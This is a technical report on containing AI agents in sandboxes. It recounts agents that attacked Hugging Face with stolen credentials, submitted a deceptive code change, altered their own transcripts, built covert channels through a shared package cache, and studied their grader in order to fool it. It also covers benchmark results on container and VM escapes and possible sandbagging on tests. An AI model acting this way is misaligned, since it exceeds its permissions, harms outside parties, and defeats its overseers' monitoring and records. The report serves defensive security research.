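The attack on Hugging Face provides the best evidence so far, because OpenAI kept the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. That text can omit or misstate what produced an action, but it is the best record available. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, a research nonprofit, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

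Most of the findings are consistent with agents pursuing their assigned task. In ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data, by exploiting a particular flaw in a target program. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, that flaw can't lead to the flag. Within hours, agents had worked out how to compute the flags without exploiting anything. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts for how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI wasn't running it, so the computed flags would have passed.

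Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. If agents are looking for solutions, the operator can keep those elsewhere, but agents trying to learn how they are judged will target the grading and monitoring software.

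Unsolved tasks seem to have driven much of the behaviour. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

A task goal doesn't explain how the agents treated one another. They freely shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Some agents ended their runs early so that others could learn from the result. One had a very large budget left. It reasoned that its chances were close to zero anyway, so it gave up little by stopping. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to stop early.

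OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a post a particular time stamp, but its interface had no way to set one, so it used administrator rights it had discovered in its environment. It was rewarded too. Probing of this kind and the more serious unauthorised messages between agents both became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI believes the messages grew out of training with an official tool for collaboration.

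The model's habit of probing when blocked and helping other copies of itself amounts to a learned goal in a modest sense. Support for the claim that it was learned comes only from OpenAI, because the agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded training. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants future investigators to find out whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

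The evidence is weakest for a lasting aim to escape. Many agents sought credentials and infrastructure, but as a means to a passing score. Some also volunteered for experiments that risked ending their own runs, which a program trying to survive would be unlikely to do. But the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). That is a personal impression, and the investigators could read only a small part of the transcripts themselves.

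Agents without long-term goals can also sustain a long effort against an isolation boundary. The agent that founded the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organised hundreds of other agents, and the project continued even though its founder's run was ending.

A designer also can't count on the model's restraint. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope and joined the attack anyway, though one refused to take part. Thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* reports that one Anthropic model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while another recognised this and continued. In preliminary tests, OpenAI reduced its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold by using the instructions and harness from its products.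 But a hundredfold reduction in the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still leave about seven, and one is enough to find a way out and tell the others.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

Most programs run into a sandbox flaw by accident, or because an attacker with limited time steers them to it. A blocked agent may spend days searching for one, and an operator may start thousands of agents at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. With 100 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. With 20,000 agents, it is about 86%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments.

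The operator can reduce the number of attempts by limiting run length and removing impossible tasks. In the running example, the harness should tell the model that a missing library is unavailable and accept "cannot complete" as an answer.

Keeping the boundary's design secret helps little. Saltzer and Schroeder advised that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. OpenAI's agents first learned about the scorer from a published paper. Later, some agents that were about to submit their work and end left behind scripts that reported to the message board when the scorer ran, so that the other agents could learn more about it. One report contained the beginning of the command that started the scorer. When the agents lacked facts, they guessed, and they attacked a real company because of a wrong guess.

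Copies of a model also communicate more easily than unrelated programs. Lampson's covert channels need a sender and a receiver that agree on a code. Two instances of the same model may arrive at the same code independently because they have the same weights. On OpenAI's message board, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes separately, about five hours apart. Other agents immediately understood messages that seemed to Wijk and colleagues to have too little context.

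Restarting an agent from a clean snapshot erases its memory of what it tried, but not any notes it left elsewhere, which it can read after the restart. An operator should therefore treat all instances of a model as one party that can communicate through anything one instance can change and another can observe.

By that standard, the running example is flawed because both customers' tool sandboxes share the same list of 300 packages, and either harness can request an addition. The model in the clinic's harness could request an obscure package, and a week later a program in the accounting firm's sandbox could check for it. Each approved request could carry up to 19 bits from one customer to the other. Keeping a separate package list for each customer closes this channel.

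Operations that are each permitted can still do harm in large numbers. The agents needed only permission to install packages to post their messages. The part of the package cache they used held about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. From a sample of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimated that more than 90% came from attempts to cheat on cyber tasks and less than 5% looked like ordinary use. Checking each request would have missed this, but limiting how many entries an agent may create would probably have caught it, so brokers should count operations as well as check them.

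The operator also can't rely on records from inside the sandbox. At least 96 of the transcripts showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the technique could have hidden more. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered commands in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless OpenAI means different logs. In the running example, the host should record each program's digest, input and result from outside the guest, and treat the guest's own log as unverified.

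### Persuading whoever reads the output

People still read an isolated model's output, and they may have permissions that the model lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, explored this with a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. He played a confined AI and tried to persuade another person, in a text conversation, to release it. Babcock and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that human factors make containment difficult. The evidence is thin, because Yudkowsky played only a few games and didn't publish the conversations, but one success is enough to show that a careful person can give in.

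OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to thwart human reviewers rather than automated graders. One agent did, however, use stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a false, innocuous description. Another had access to an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the message board for consent, and ethical objections stopped the plan.

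The agents put more pressure on one another. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent tried to delay, but decided to keep its promise after another told it that its score was already lost and that its result would save hundreds.

AI reviewers may be open to similar influence. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read by hand, so they analysed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summary of the malicious code change did not make clear that the change was deceptive. A second instance wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no specific lies in the analysis but weren't confident that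 they would have caught one. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the tool this time, but thinks that will probably change.

The safest measure is to show the reader less of the model's own text. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an alarm may have to censor details of its trigger, since the AI may have written them for the person who responds. In the running example, an alarm could show that the broker refused 14 calls to an unapproved recipient, without quoting them. An investigator who needs the full text should read it in a role that cannot loosen the boundary.

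### Earlier proposals for confining an AI

Long before AI agents had tools, researchers asked whether people could safely use a machine more intelligent than they were. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", a confined AI that only answers questions. Even without tools, an oracle affects the world if people act on its answers.

Roman Yampolskiy also treated the same problem as one of computer security in 2012. Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, credit that work with classifying communication by how much information passes, proposing a protocol meant to keep hidden messages out of the AI's answers, and suggesting that people ask only "safe questions". All of these restrict what an AI can tell people as well as what it can do to a computer.

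The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues use the "AI drives" thesis to explain an AI's motives. According to this thesis, an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop the same subgoals, including preserving itself, improving itself and acquiring resources. It would therefore try to falsify tests, disable monitors and gain access to other computers. The 2026 incidents partly fit this thesis. OpenAI's agents acquired resources and tried to falsify records, but they did so for a score, and some gave up their own runs.

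Babcock and colleagues agree with the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. They want it only for the testing period, while developers try to build an AI that has learned human values and doesn't resist correction. Such an AI wouldn't need a container, but developers are unlikely to get it right on the first attempt.

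An air gap, meaning no network connection at all, is not enough to contain an AI that pursues its own goals, because the AI could still corrupt the test results, the monitoring or the hardware it runs on. A single sandbox is not enough either. In the paper's search of a public vulnerability database, every major virtualisation and sandboxing product examined had had critical flaws within the previous two years. The paper recommends combining several dissimilar mechanisms, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all, and adding internal boundaries that keep the AI from finding or disabling the alarms that monitor it.

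Containment also conflicts with usefulness. Babcock and colleagues distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, and at the heavy end the AI can't send any message complex enough to manipulate a person. An engine that can only choose among eight answers comes close to this, but it would be too limited to sell as an assistant. A container that is too inconvenient can also be less safe than a lighter one, because a researcher who reaches its limits may disable something essential to get the work done. Babcock and colleagues therefore propose that container builders work with AI researchers and test their designs against the tools those researchers use.

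OpenAI's package service is an example of this conflict. Babcock and colleagues' argument is a reason to find out which packages researchers need before deciding how to supply them.

### How Guillotine separates the model from its supervisor

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a computer designed for confinement from the processor up. Its central component is a hypervisor, the software that supervises a virtual machine. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with its guest, so side channels may expose the hypervisor's workings to the guest. Guillotine therefore has two kinds of core. Model cores run the model's software, which in this report's terms is mainly the inference engine. Hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor and have their own memory and caches, to which the model cores have no physical connection.

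A hypervisor core, by contrast, can pause a model core, read and change its memory and registers, clear its caches, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off. It can also lock the model core's page tables after start-up, so that software running there can't create new executable pages or alter existing ones. The lock is meant to prevent a model from adding code to improve itself. Mickens and colleagues expect it to add little overhead, because the hardware only has to track where the permitted executable regions begin and end. Apple protects its kernels in a similar way.

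Model cores can't reach any device directly, including a GPU. They have to use ports, which are capabilities that the hypervisor grants for one particular device. In the running example, a worker process copies the clinic's 8-kilobyte prompt to a GPU by adding a command to a queue. In Guillotine, the same copy would take a longer route:

1. The hypervisor has granted the engine a port for that GPU. The port corresponds to an address in a block of memory that both kinds of core can reach.
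2. A model core places the prompt and a description of the copy in this block, then writes to the port's address. The write interrupts a hypervisor core. Hardware limits the rate of interrupts, so the engine can't paralyse the supervisor with a flood of them.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and can log it for a misbehaviour detector. As with any shared memory, an implementation should check a private copy of the request.
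4. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor core operates the GPU itself. It puts the result in the shared block and interrupts the model core.

The hypervisor can be fairly simple because it doesn't have to share a core among guests or emulate devices. Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof of its correctness, like the one for seL4. Before the operator loads a model, the hardware has to prove that it is genuine and runs the right hypervisor. A Guillotine machine identifies itself on the network with a special certificate, so others know they are dealing with a potentially dangerous model. It refuses connections from other Guillotine machines to keep models from improving one another.

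### Changing the level of isolation

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The last three rely on physical measures, in case the model has defeated the software.

| Level | What the model can use | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Every port it holds | Running |
| Probation | Restricted inputs or outputs, possibly with more logging | Running |
| Severed | No ports | Model cores stay on for examination |
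| Offline | Nothing | All cores off; network and power cables disconnected |
| Decapitation | Nothing | As offline, with cables that somebody has to replace |
| Immolation | Nothing | Destroyed by fire, flooding or other physical means |

Suppose the detector finds unexplained data in the engine's memory. It alerts the control console, an administrators' computer with its own wiring to the hypervisor cores. The console signals the hypervisor to close every port, which moves the model from standard to severed isolation. The hypervisor cores pause the model cores and read their memory. If the data is harmless, at least five of the seven administrators must approve the return to standard isolation. If it looks like an attack, three can take the machine offline.

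The hypervisor software can raise the isolation level by itself but never lower it, so a model that took over the hypervisor could not use the official procedure to release itself.

The voting rule also makes persuasion harder. A model has to win over five of the seven administrators to loosen its isolation, and it needs the same number to prevent a tightening, since any three it hasn't won over could order one. If it has a 20% chance with each administrator and the chances are independent, it wins over at least five about 0.5% of the time. With a 50% chance each, that rises to 23%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because administrators talk to one another and may all read the same convincing report. The rule also lets three mistaken or malicious administrators stop the service and, as the paper states it, order its destruction.

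The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline. An attacker who cuts the connection therefore shuts the model down instead of freeing it from supervision. Heartbeats don't help against an attacker who takes over a hypervisor core and keeps sending them.

### What Guillotine leaves open

Mickens and colleagues report no implementation or measurements. The design needs new processors, and it could slow serving substantially because every GPU command passes through a second core. In the running example, each GPU holds 35 GB of weights and, at 2 terabytes per second, needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to read them for one token. If the engine sends each GPU 1,000 commands per token and each check takes 5 microseconds, the checks add 5 milliseconds, or 29%. The command count and check time are guesses,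 and measuring them would require a prototype. The engine could combine commands to save time, but the hypervisor would then have to examine more in each request.

The lock on executable pages stops new machine code from running on a model core, but a Python interpreter already there can still run new Python programs, which the processor handles as data. An engine on model cores should therefore not contain an interpreter. GPU programs also reach the device as data, so the hypervisor would have to approve them separately.

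The misbehaviour detector is a bigger gap. It belongs to the trusted computing base, yet Mickens and colleagues deliberately leave it unspecified. They list methods that could fit, some of which examine or alter the model's internal calculations, while others filter its prompts and replies. The hardware can give any of these a protected place to run and complete data, but it can't determine whether a request is reasonable. If a detector examines a million requests per day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, it raises ten false alarms a day, and administrators are likely to stop taking them seriously.

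Guillotine would have had to rely mostly on this detector against OpenAI's agents, which attacked through tools and a package service and did not need to take over an inference engine. Guillotine would have provided access to that service through a port, and each request to install a package or create a folder would have looked ordinary. Refusing connections between Guillotine machines would not have helped either, because the agents met on a server they were all allowed to use.

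The threat model covers a deployed model whose training is over, but the incidents at OpenAI occurred during training and evaluation. Guillotine could probably supervise an evaluation much as it would a deployed model. Training, however, has to change the weights, and Mickens and colleagues want to keep model cores from modifying the memory pages that hold the weights. A version for training would need a different rule. It would also have to supervise the many short-lived environments with tools that make up much of the work in training an agent.

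The administrators' vote might have been more useful than the special processors. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run did not need to stop. If any three of seven named people could have cut the run's connections, they might have acted sooner. The vote requires no new hardware, but three of those people must be awake and understand the alert.

### Reasons for acting early

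Mickens and colleagues concede that their 2025 discussion of rogue general AI is speculative, because no such AI existed. They argue that waiting for proof has gone badly before. Scientists predicted global warming decades before the public paid attention, and energy companies suppressed some of their own researchers' findings. Social media companies knew of concerns about mental health and misinformation but gave them low priority. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues gave a practical reason to start early. Secure systems need time, review by many independent experts and repeated revision. Some improvements may take even longer because they require deeper changes to software than bug fixes. There might also be no second chance after an AI escapes. Work that starts only when a dangerous AI is imminent will therefore come too late.

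These arguments support early research more than they support any particular design, since an early designer may prepare for the wrong attack. Guillotine's hardware is designed to contain a model that studies its supervisor through side channels, while the agents of 2026 found easier ways out through ordinary services. But as operators close those routes, a capable agent has more reason to attack the processor, and hardware whose design begins only then will take years to reach a data centre.

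### What the running example can borrow

An operator can copy parts of Guillotine's design with ordinary equipment. The engine already has its own machine, so it shares no cores or memory with the harnesses and brokers that check its output. The operator adds a network switch between the two machines, and neither machine can configure it. A monitoring computer controls the switch over separate wiring.

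Three levels below normal operation are enough. At the first, probation, the brokers refuse every outgoing message, but customers can still ask questions. At the second, severed, the engine loses its network connection but stays on so that staff can examine its memory. At the third, offline, the engine is switched off. There is little reason to add a fourth level for destroying the server if it is rented.

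A small company doesn't have seven administrators, but it could let any one of three employees tighten the isolation and require two to relax it. If a model again had a 20% chance of persuading each person, it would get the isolation relaxed about 10% of the time. That is much worse than Guillotine's 0.5%, but half the risk of relying on one person. To stop the employees from tightening the isolation, the model would have to persuade all three, which has a 0.8% chance.

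The switch should also disconnect the engine if the monitoring computer sends nothing for 30 seconds. If that computer crashes once a month and takes ten minutes to restart, both customers lose about ten minutes of service a month. The accounting firm will hardly notice, but the clinic should keep a way to look up its appointments without the assistant.

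## Testing whether the boundary holds

The design limits what each compartment of the running example can reach. To test whether the machines enforce those limits, the operator has to let a capable agent try to break out in an environment where an escape does no harm. The result is easy to misread because the agent may escape by a route the tester didn't mean to include, or give up for reasons unrelated to the sandbox.

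### Stating a claim that a test can contradict

The claim "the sandbox is secure" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who attacks, for how long, or what counts as an escape. Singh and colleagues propose a fixed form for such claims. The tester names the sandbox, the assumptions, the means of intervention and the method of measurement, then states which property the contained system had in the scenarios they ran and how uncertain that result is. The tester states the implications for real use separately, and these hold only as far as the assumptions do.

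For the tool sandboxes in the running example, the test result might read, "In 3,000 attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, model M, with administrator rights inside the microVM, never read the planted file on the host." The operator might conclude that programs written for customers can't reach the host in real use either. That conclusion assumes that the production server has the same software versions and settings, that the logs would have revealed an escape, and that no attack in a customer's program is more skilful than model M's. If somebody later finds an escape, the operator can work out which assumption was wrong and which other claims depended on it.

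### A sandbox inside a sandbox

1. Put the sandbox under test inside a second, stronger one that contains nothing of value.
2. Plant a harmless target between the two boundaries, such as a file with a random string in it.
3. Give the agent a command line in the inner sandbox and tell it to retrieve the string. A program outside both sandboxes compares its answer with the original.
4. Open a known hole in the inner sandbox on purpose and check that the agent can use it. If it can't, its failure against the intact sandbox means little.
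5. Change one thing at a time: the model, the number of tokens it may use, the hints it gets, or the sandbox's settings.
6. Record crashes, partial break-ins and abandoned attempts as well as escapes, and read the transcripts of successful runs to see which route the agent took.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, an open benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute that uses this nested arrangement. The agent works in a container inside a virtual machine, and the target file is on the virtual machine's disk. An agent that escapes from the container can read the file but is still inside the virtual machine.

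The outer boundary has to be harder to break than whatever the agent is supposed to attack. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must find a flaw in a well-reviewed cryptographic library on an average Linux system. Escaping the container may be easier than finding the flaw, and an agent that reads the answers on the host gets full marks without analysing the library.

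While Marchand and colleagues were developing their benchmark, models also found four unintended routes to the target. Two relied on default credentials that the set-up software had left on the virtual machine, and two relied on a kernel flaw other than the one under test. Marchand and colleagues closed these routes, but an operator who finds such a route in testing should also check whether the production servers have it.

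The program that scores the test needs protection too. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), many benchmarks run their grading tests in the environment that the agent has just modified. A grader outside that environment can still be attacked through malformed files or output that exhausts its memory. A grader that only compares two short strings leaves an attacker very few ways to interfere with it.

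In the running example, the inner sandbox is already a microVM, so another virtual machine would be a poor choice for the outer sandbox. Both would probably rely on KVM, and a single flaw there could let the agent escape both. The operator should instead use a spare server, connected only to the computer that relays the model's commands.

### Results from SandboxEscapeBench

The benchmark, first published in March 2026, has 18 tasks in three layers. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines. Eight concern the software that starts containers, along with that software's settings, and six concern the kernel. Marchand and colleagues planted a known weakness in each task and ran each model five times per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. They rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete it.

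| Difficulty | Tasks | Time for a professional | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 84% |

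The paper is inconsistent about Opus 4.5. Its text reports no successes at levels 4 and 5, but its full results include two on one level 5 task. It also gives the model's overall success rate variously as 49%, 52% and 56%. These discrepancies don't change the pattern. The two easiest levels consist mostly of careless settings, such as a container with full privileges or access to Docker's control interface, and both of the original leading models escaped every time at these levels.

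Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, has since overtaken those scores, solving every task at least once in five attempts. Marchand and colleagues gave it and the other newer models 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget, so the larger budget may explain part of the gain. Mythos Preview also did much better at level 5 than at level 4, which suggests that the time a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

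Across all tasks, the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points, so a sandbox that holds at 100,000 tokens may still fail at a million. Many runs cost around $1. Individual tasks followed this trend less closely. Some escapes needed a minimum amount of work in one long attempt, while others could happen in any of several short attempts, so a tester should try both.

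Hints about the planted weakness roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks, but GPT-5 gained little from them once it had used 100,000 tokens. Runs with hints are worth including because a real agent may get the same information from another agent's notes.

GPT-5.2 scored 27%, against about 50% for its predecessor. Marchand and colleagues suspect a change in training. GPT-5.2 also stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and in about 46% of all runs it wrote something that resembled a refusal. An operator who tested a sandbox only with GPT-5.2 could easily conclude that the boundary was strong when the model had stopped early or refused. Testers should therefore count abandoned runs separately.

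Crashes matter for the same reason. In the longer runs, agents sometimes broke their own sandbox while attacking it and could no longer issue commands. The benchmark counts this as a failure to escape, which makes sense because an attacker needs to keep going. For the operator, it is a partial failure of the boundary, especially in the 18 cases where the whole virtual machine stopped responding, because other customers' containers could have been on it. Of Mythos Preview's 90 runs, 76 ended in an escape and the other 14 in a crash, so no run ended with the agent contained and the sandbox still working.

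An operator can't use these results to estimate how likely a well-maintained container is to fail. The weaknesses were deliberate, nobody was monitoring, and the agents knew they were supposed to escape. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) notes that the original tests revealed no new flaws, and that the AI Security Institute keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. The sample is also very small. If a model fails a task in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 43%, by the paper's own confidence intervals. With more runs and no escapes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, which is about 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000.

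Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises, at minimum, a hypervisor with a container inside it.

### Bad configuration or an inadequate mechanism

That advice assumes that a virtual machine is much harder to escape than a container. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the model GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary virtual machine on Dinaburg's computer three times, by his count. The first two escapes used flaws that were already public, and the third, after he had updated the software, relied partly on unknown ones.

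Dinaburg concludes that nobody can still assume a mere virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. Schneier (2026) quotes the findings in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, introducing them with "It won't work". Abdollahi and colleagues go further and say that incident reviews show determined agents escaping from processes, containers and virtual machines. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack doesn't support this claim for virtual machines, since it describes no escape to the physical host.

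Others see the escapes as a maintenance problem. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) treats the Trail of Bits test as a reason to patch faster and use virtual machines with a smaller attack surface. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that many sandboxes are poorly built and that the Hugging Face attack would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. *Who Grades the Agent?* accepts that agents have escaped from containers and found new bugs in virtual machines, but assumes that defenders using similar agents will get those bugs patched.

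Part of the disagreement is about what "configuration" includes. An exposed control interface is clearly a configuration error, and a known flaw that nobody has patched is at least a maintenance error, but an unknown flaw is neither. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, reports that even the maker of OpenAI's package software didn't know about the flaw the agents used. But OpenAI's choice to let the sandboxes use that software was a matter of configuration.

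A tester could settle much of this by running the same agents, with the same budgets, against several isolation mechanisms, each in its default state and again fully patched with every unnecessary feature removed. The tester would then attribute each escape to careless settings, a known flaw, or an unknown flaw. If escapes from the patched, minimal versions became very rare and stayed rare as budgets grew, those who blame configuration would be largely right. If escapes remained common, even a carefully configured standard virtual machine would not be enough.

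The tester should also fix each flaw the agents find and run the test again. Patching can catch up with the attackers if each new escape takes much longer than the last, but not if the time between escapes stays the same.

The experiment needs 2,400 runs to test Docker, gVisor, Firecracker and QEMU in two states each, with 300 runs per combination. That would cost $2,400 at $1 per run, and perhaps $96,000 at 40 times the budget, which a large developer could afford. Yet *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) says that no benchmark equivalent to SandboxEscapeBench covers gVisor, Firecracker or similar engines. According to InfoQ's summary, Firecracker provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained, which is too vague to give a rate.

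For now, an operator shouldn't rely on an ordinary virtual machine with a large monitor alone to contain a model skilled at hacking, because the evidence against that setup is strong. Nobody has comparable evidence about a small monitor on a fully patched host. The running example can keep Firecracker, provided that the operator installs kernel updates quickly and has a plan for when a program takes over the host.

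### Grading the evidence

An escape rate is one part of the case for a sandbox. Singh and colleagues define fifteen dimensions of evidence, each graded Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent for a particular claim. Unclear evidence counts as Absent. The dimensions include containment, observability (whether the records capture what happened), reproducibility, and how well the test represents real attacks. Several others, such as the realism of motors and sensors, matter mainly for robots.

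The tester lists the dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the claim, and the claim gets the lowest grade among them. In symbols, the grade of a claim *D* is

L(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every necessary dimension *d*,

where *e*(*d*) is the grade for that dimension.

One of the paper's worked cases considers whether an agent can safely work with real accounts because it completes most of its tasks on simulated websites and tools. The test records can be complete and repeatable, which earns two Strong grades. If the tests included no injected instructions, the evidence about attacks is Weak. Nothing shows that the permission checks would hold with real accounts, so the evidence for containment is Absent, and so is support for the whole claim. The tests may still support the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the simulated tools.

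Suppose the operator in the running example has 3,000 runs without an escape and can repeat them exactly, but the host's logs don't record crashes. Containment and reproducibility might be rated Strong, but observability is Weak, so the claim as a whole is Weak. The operator would need better logging to raise that rating, even after another 10,000 runs.

The method depends heavily on judgement. A tester who overlooks a necessary dimension gets a better grade, and reasonable people will disagree about the grades. Pairs of experts disagreed even on a simpler question, how hard each SandboxEscapeBench task was. They chose the same rating for only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, though they rarely differed by more than one level. Singh and colleagues also warn that the result is not a probability of safety, and that Strong grades throughout don't prove the evidence is sufficient.

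The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which the TechRadar piece describes, grades the design instead. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including computing, files, network, credentials and logging, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A rule the program can ignore scores 1. A rule the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3, and a resource that doesn't exist inside the sandbox scores 4. The tool sandboxes in the running example have no network card, so they would score 4 for the network.

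When an operator combines several products, the taxonomy uses the best score in each layer. This is consistent with the lowest-grade rule, because a strong network barrier can make up for a weak one but not for exposed credentials. However, the combined score could mislead if a weakness in one product lets an attacker switch off another. The taxonomy includes scores for 26 products, nearly all inferred from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The TechRadar piece also points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, or how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

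### What a passed test cannot show

A test covers only the models, budgets, versions and routes that the tester tried. A new model or a routine update can make its results out of date, as Mythos Preview did to SandboxEscapeBench's original results within two months. No number of test runs can replace a formal proof such as seL4's.

The agent may also not have tried its best. A model that recognises a test and has reason to hide its ability could fail on purpose, and the tester would see the same result as if the sandbox were strong. Checking that the model can exploit a known flaw in the sandbox helps only if the model doesn't hold back there too.

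A test result is also no more reliable than its records. Singh and colleagues distinguish between an attack that escapes a sandbox and one that corrupts the evidence about the sandbox. Someone who deletes the runs that crashed, or an agent that changes its own log, can make a weak boundary look strong.

Engineers in older industries therefore treat tests as one part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash during tests. They criticise AI developers for arguing that a model is safe because they could find nothing wrong with it shortly before release. In the running example, the argument would include the division into compartments, the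 limits on each interface and the plan for responding to an escape. The 3,000 runs would support only the part about the microVM.

### Repeated runs and stacked layers

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping in any single run. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%.

The operator's 3,000 runs without an escape put the upper limit on the escape rate at this same rate, so the operator still can't rule out that 1,000 serious attempts would more likely than not produce an escape. Most customers' tasks involve no escape attempt, so the risk accumulates much more slowly in ordinary use than in a cyber evaluation, where every agent is attacking something.

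The runs are independent only if each starts with no knowledge of the others. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents passed their methods on. Suppose the 1,000 runs happen one after another, and once one agent escapes, every later agent learns how and escapes too. The chance of at least one escape is still 63%, but the expected number of escapes rises from 1 to about 368.

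Sharing partial results makes even the first escape more likely. If an escape takes two discoveries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run, an isolated agent has to make both itself, and the chance that any of 1,000 such agents escapes is about 0.1%. If the agents can leave notes, one can make the first discovery and a later one the second, and the chance rises to about 26%. A tester who resets everything between runs would miss this effect. If agents in production share a package cache or a file store, some of the tests have to include that shared storage.

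One model may also miss the same flaw in every one of a thousand attempts, while a different model might find it quickly. The upper limit of 3 divided by the number of runs therefore applies only to the model and settings in the test.

The same problem affects layers. If two layers each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats both at once. The common cause occurs in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of attempts, and the remaining failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. Both layers then fail in 0.00108 of attempts, or about 1 in 900.

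Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures. If the operator eliminated every separate failure in both layers, the risk would fall only to 1 in 1,000. Reducing the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth of failures would lower it to about 1 in 5,000, even if each layer still failed as often as before.

When two layers fail together, the common cause is often something ordinary that they share, such as a kernel, an administrator's password, or a package server. Singh and colleagues make the same point about controls that rely on one clock or one chain of authority.

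In the running example, the microVMs on the ordinary server count as only one layer against an attack on KVM, because a single flaw there could defeat them all. The engine's separate machine is a second layer, unless the two machines have something else in common.

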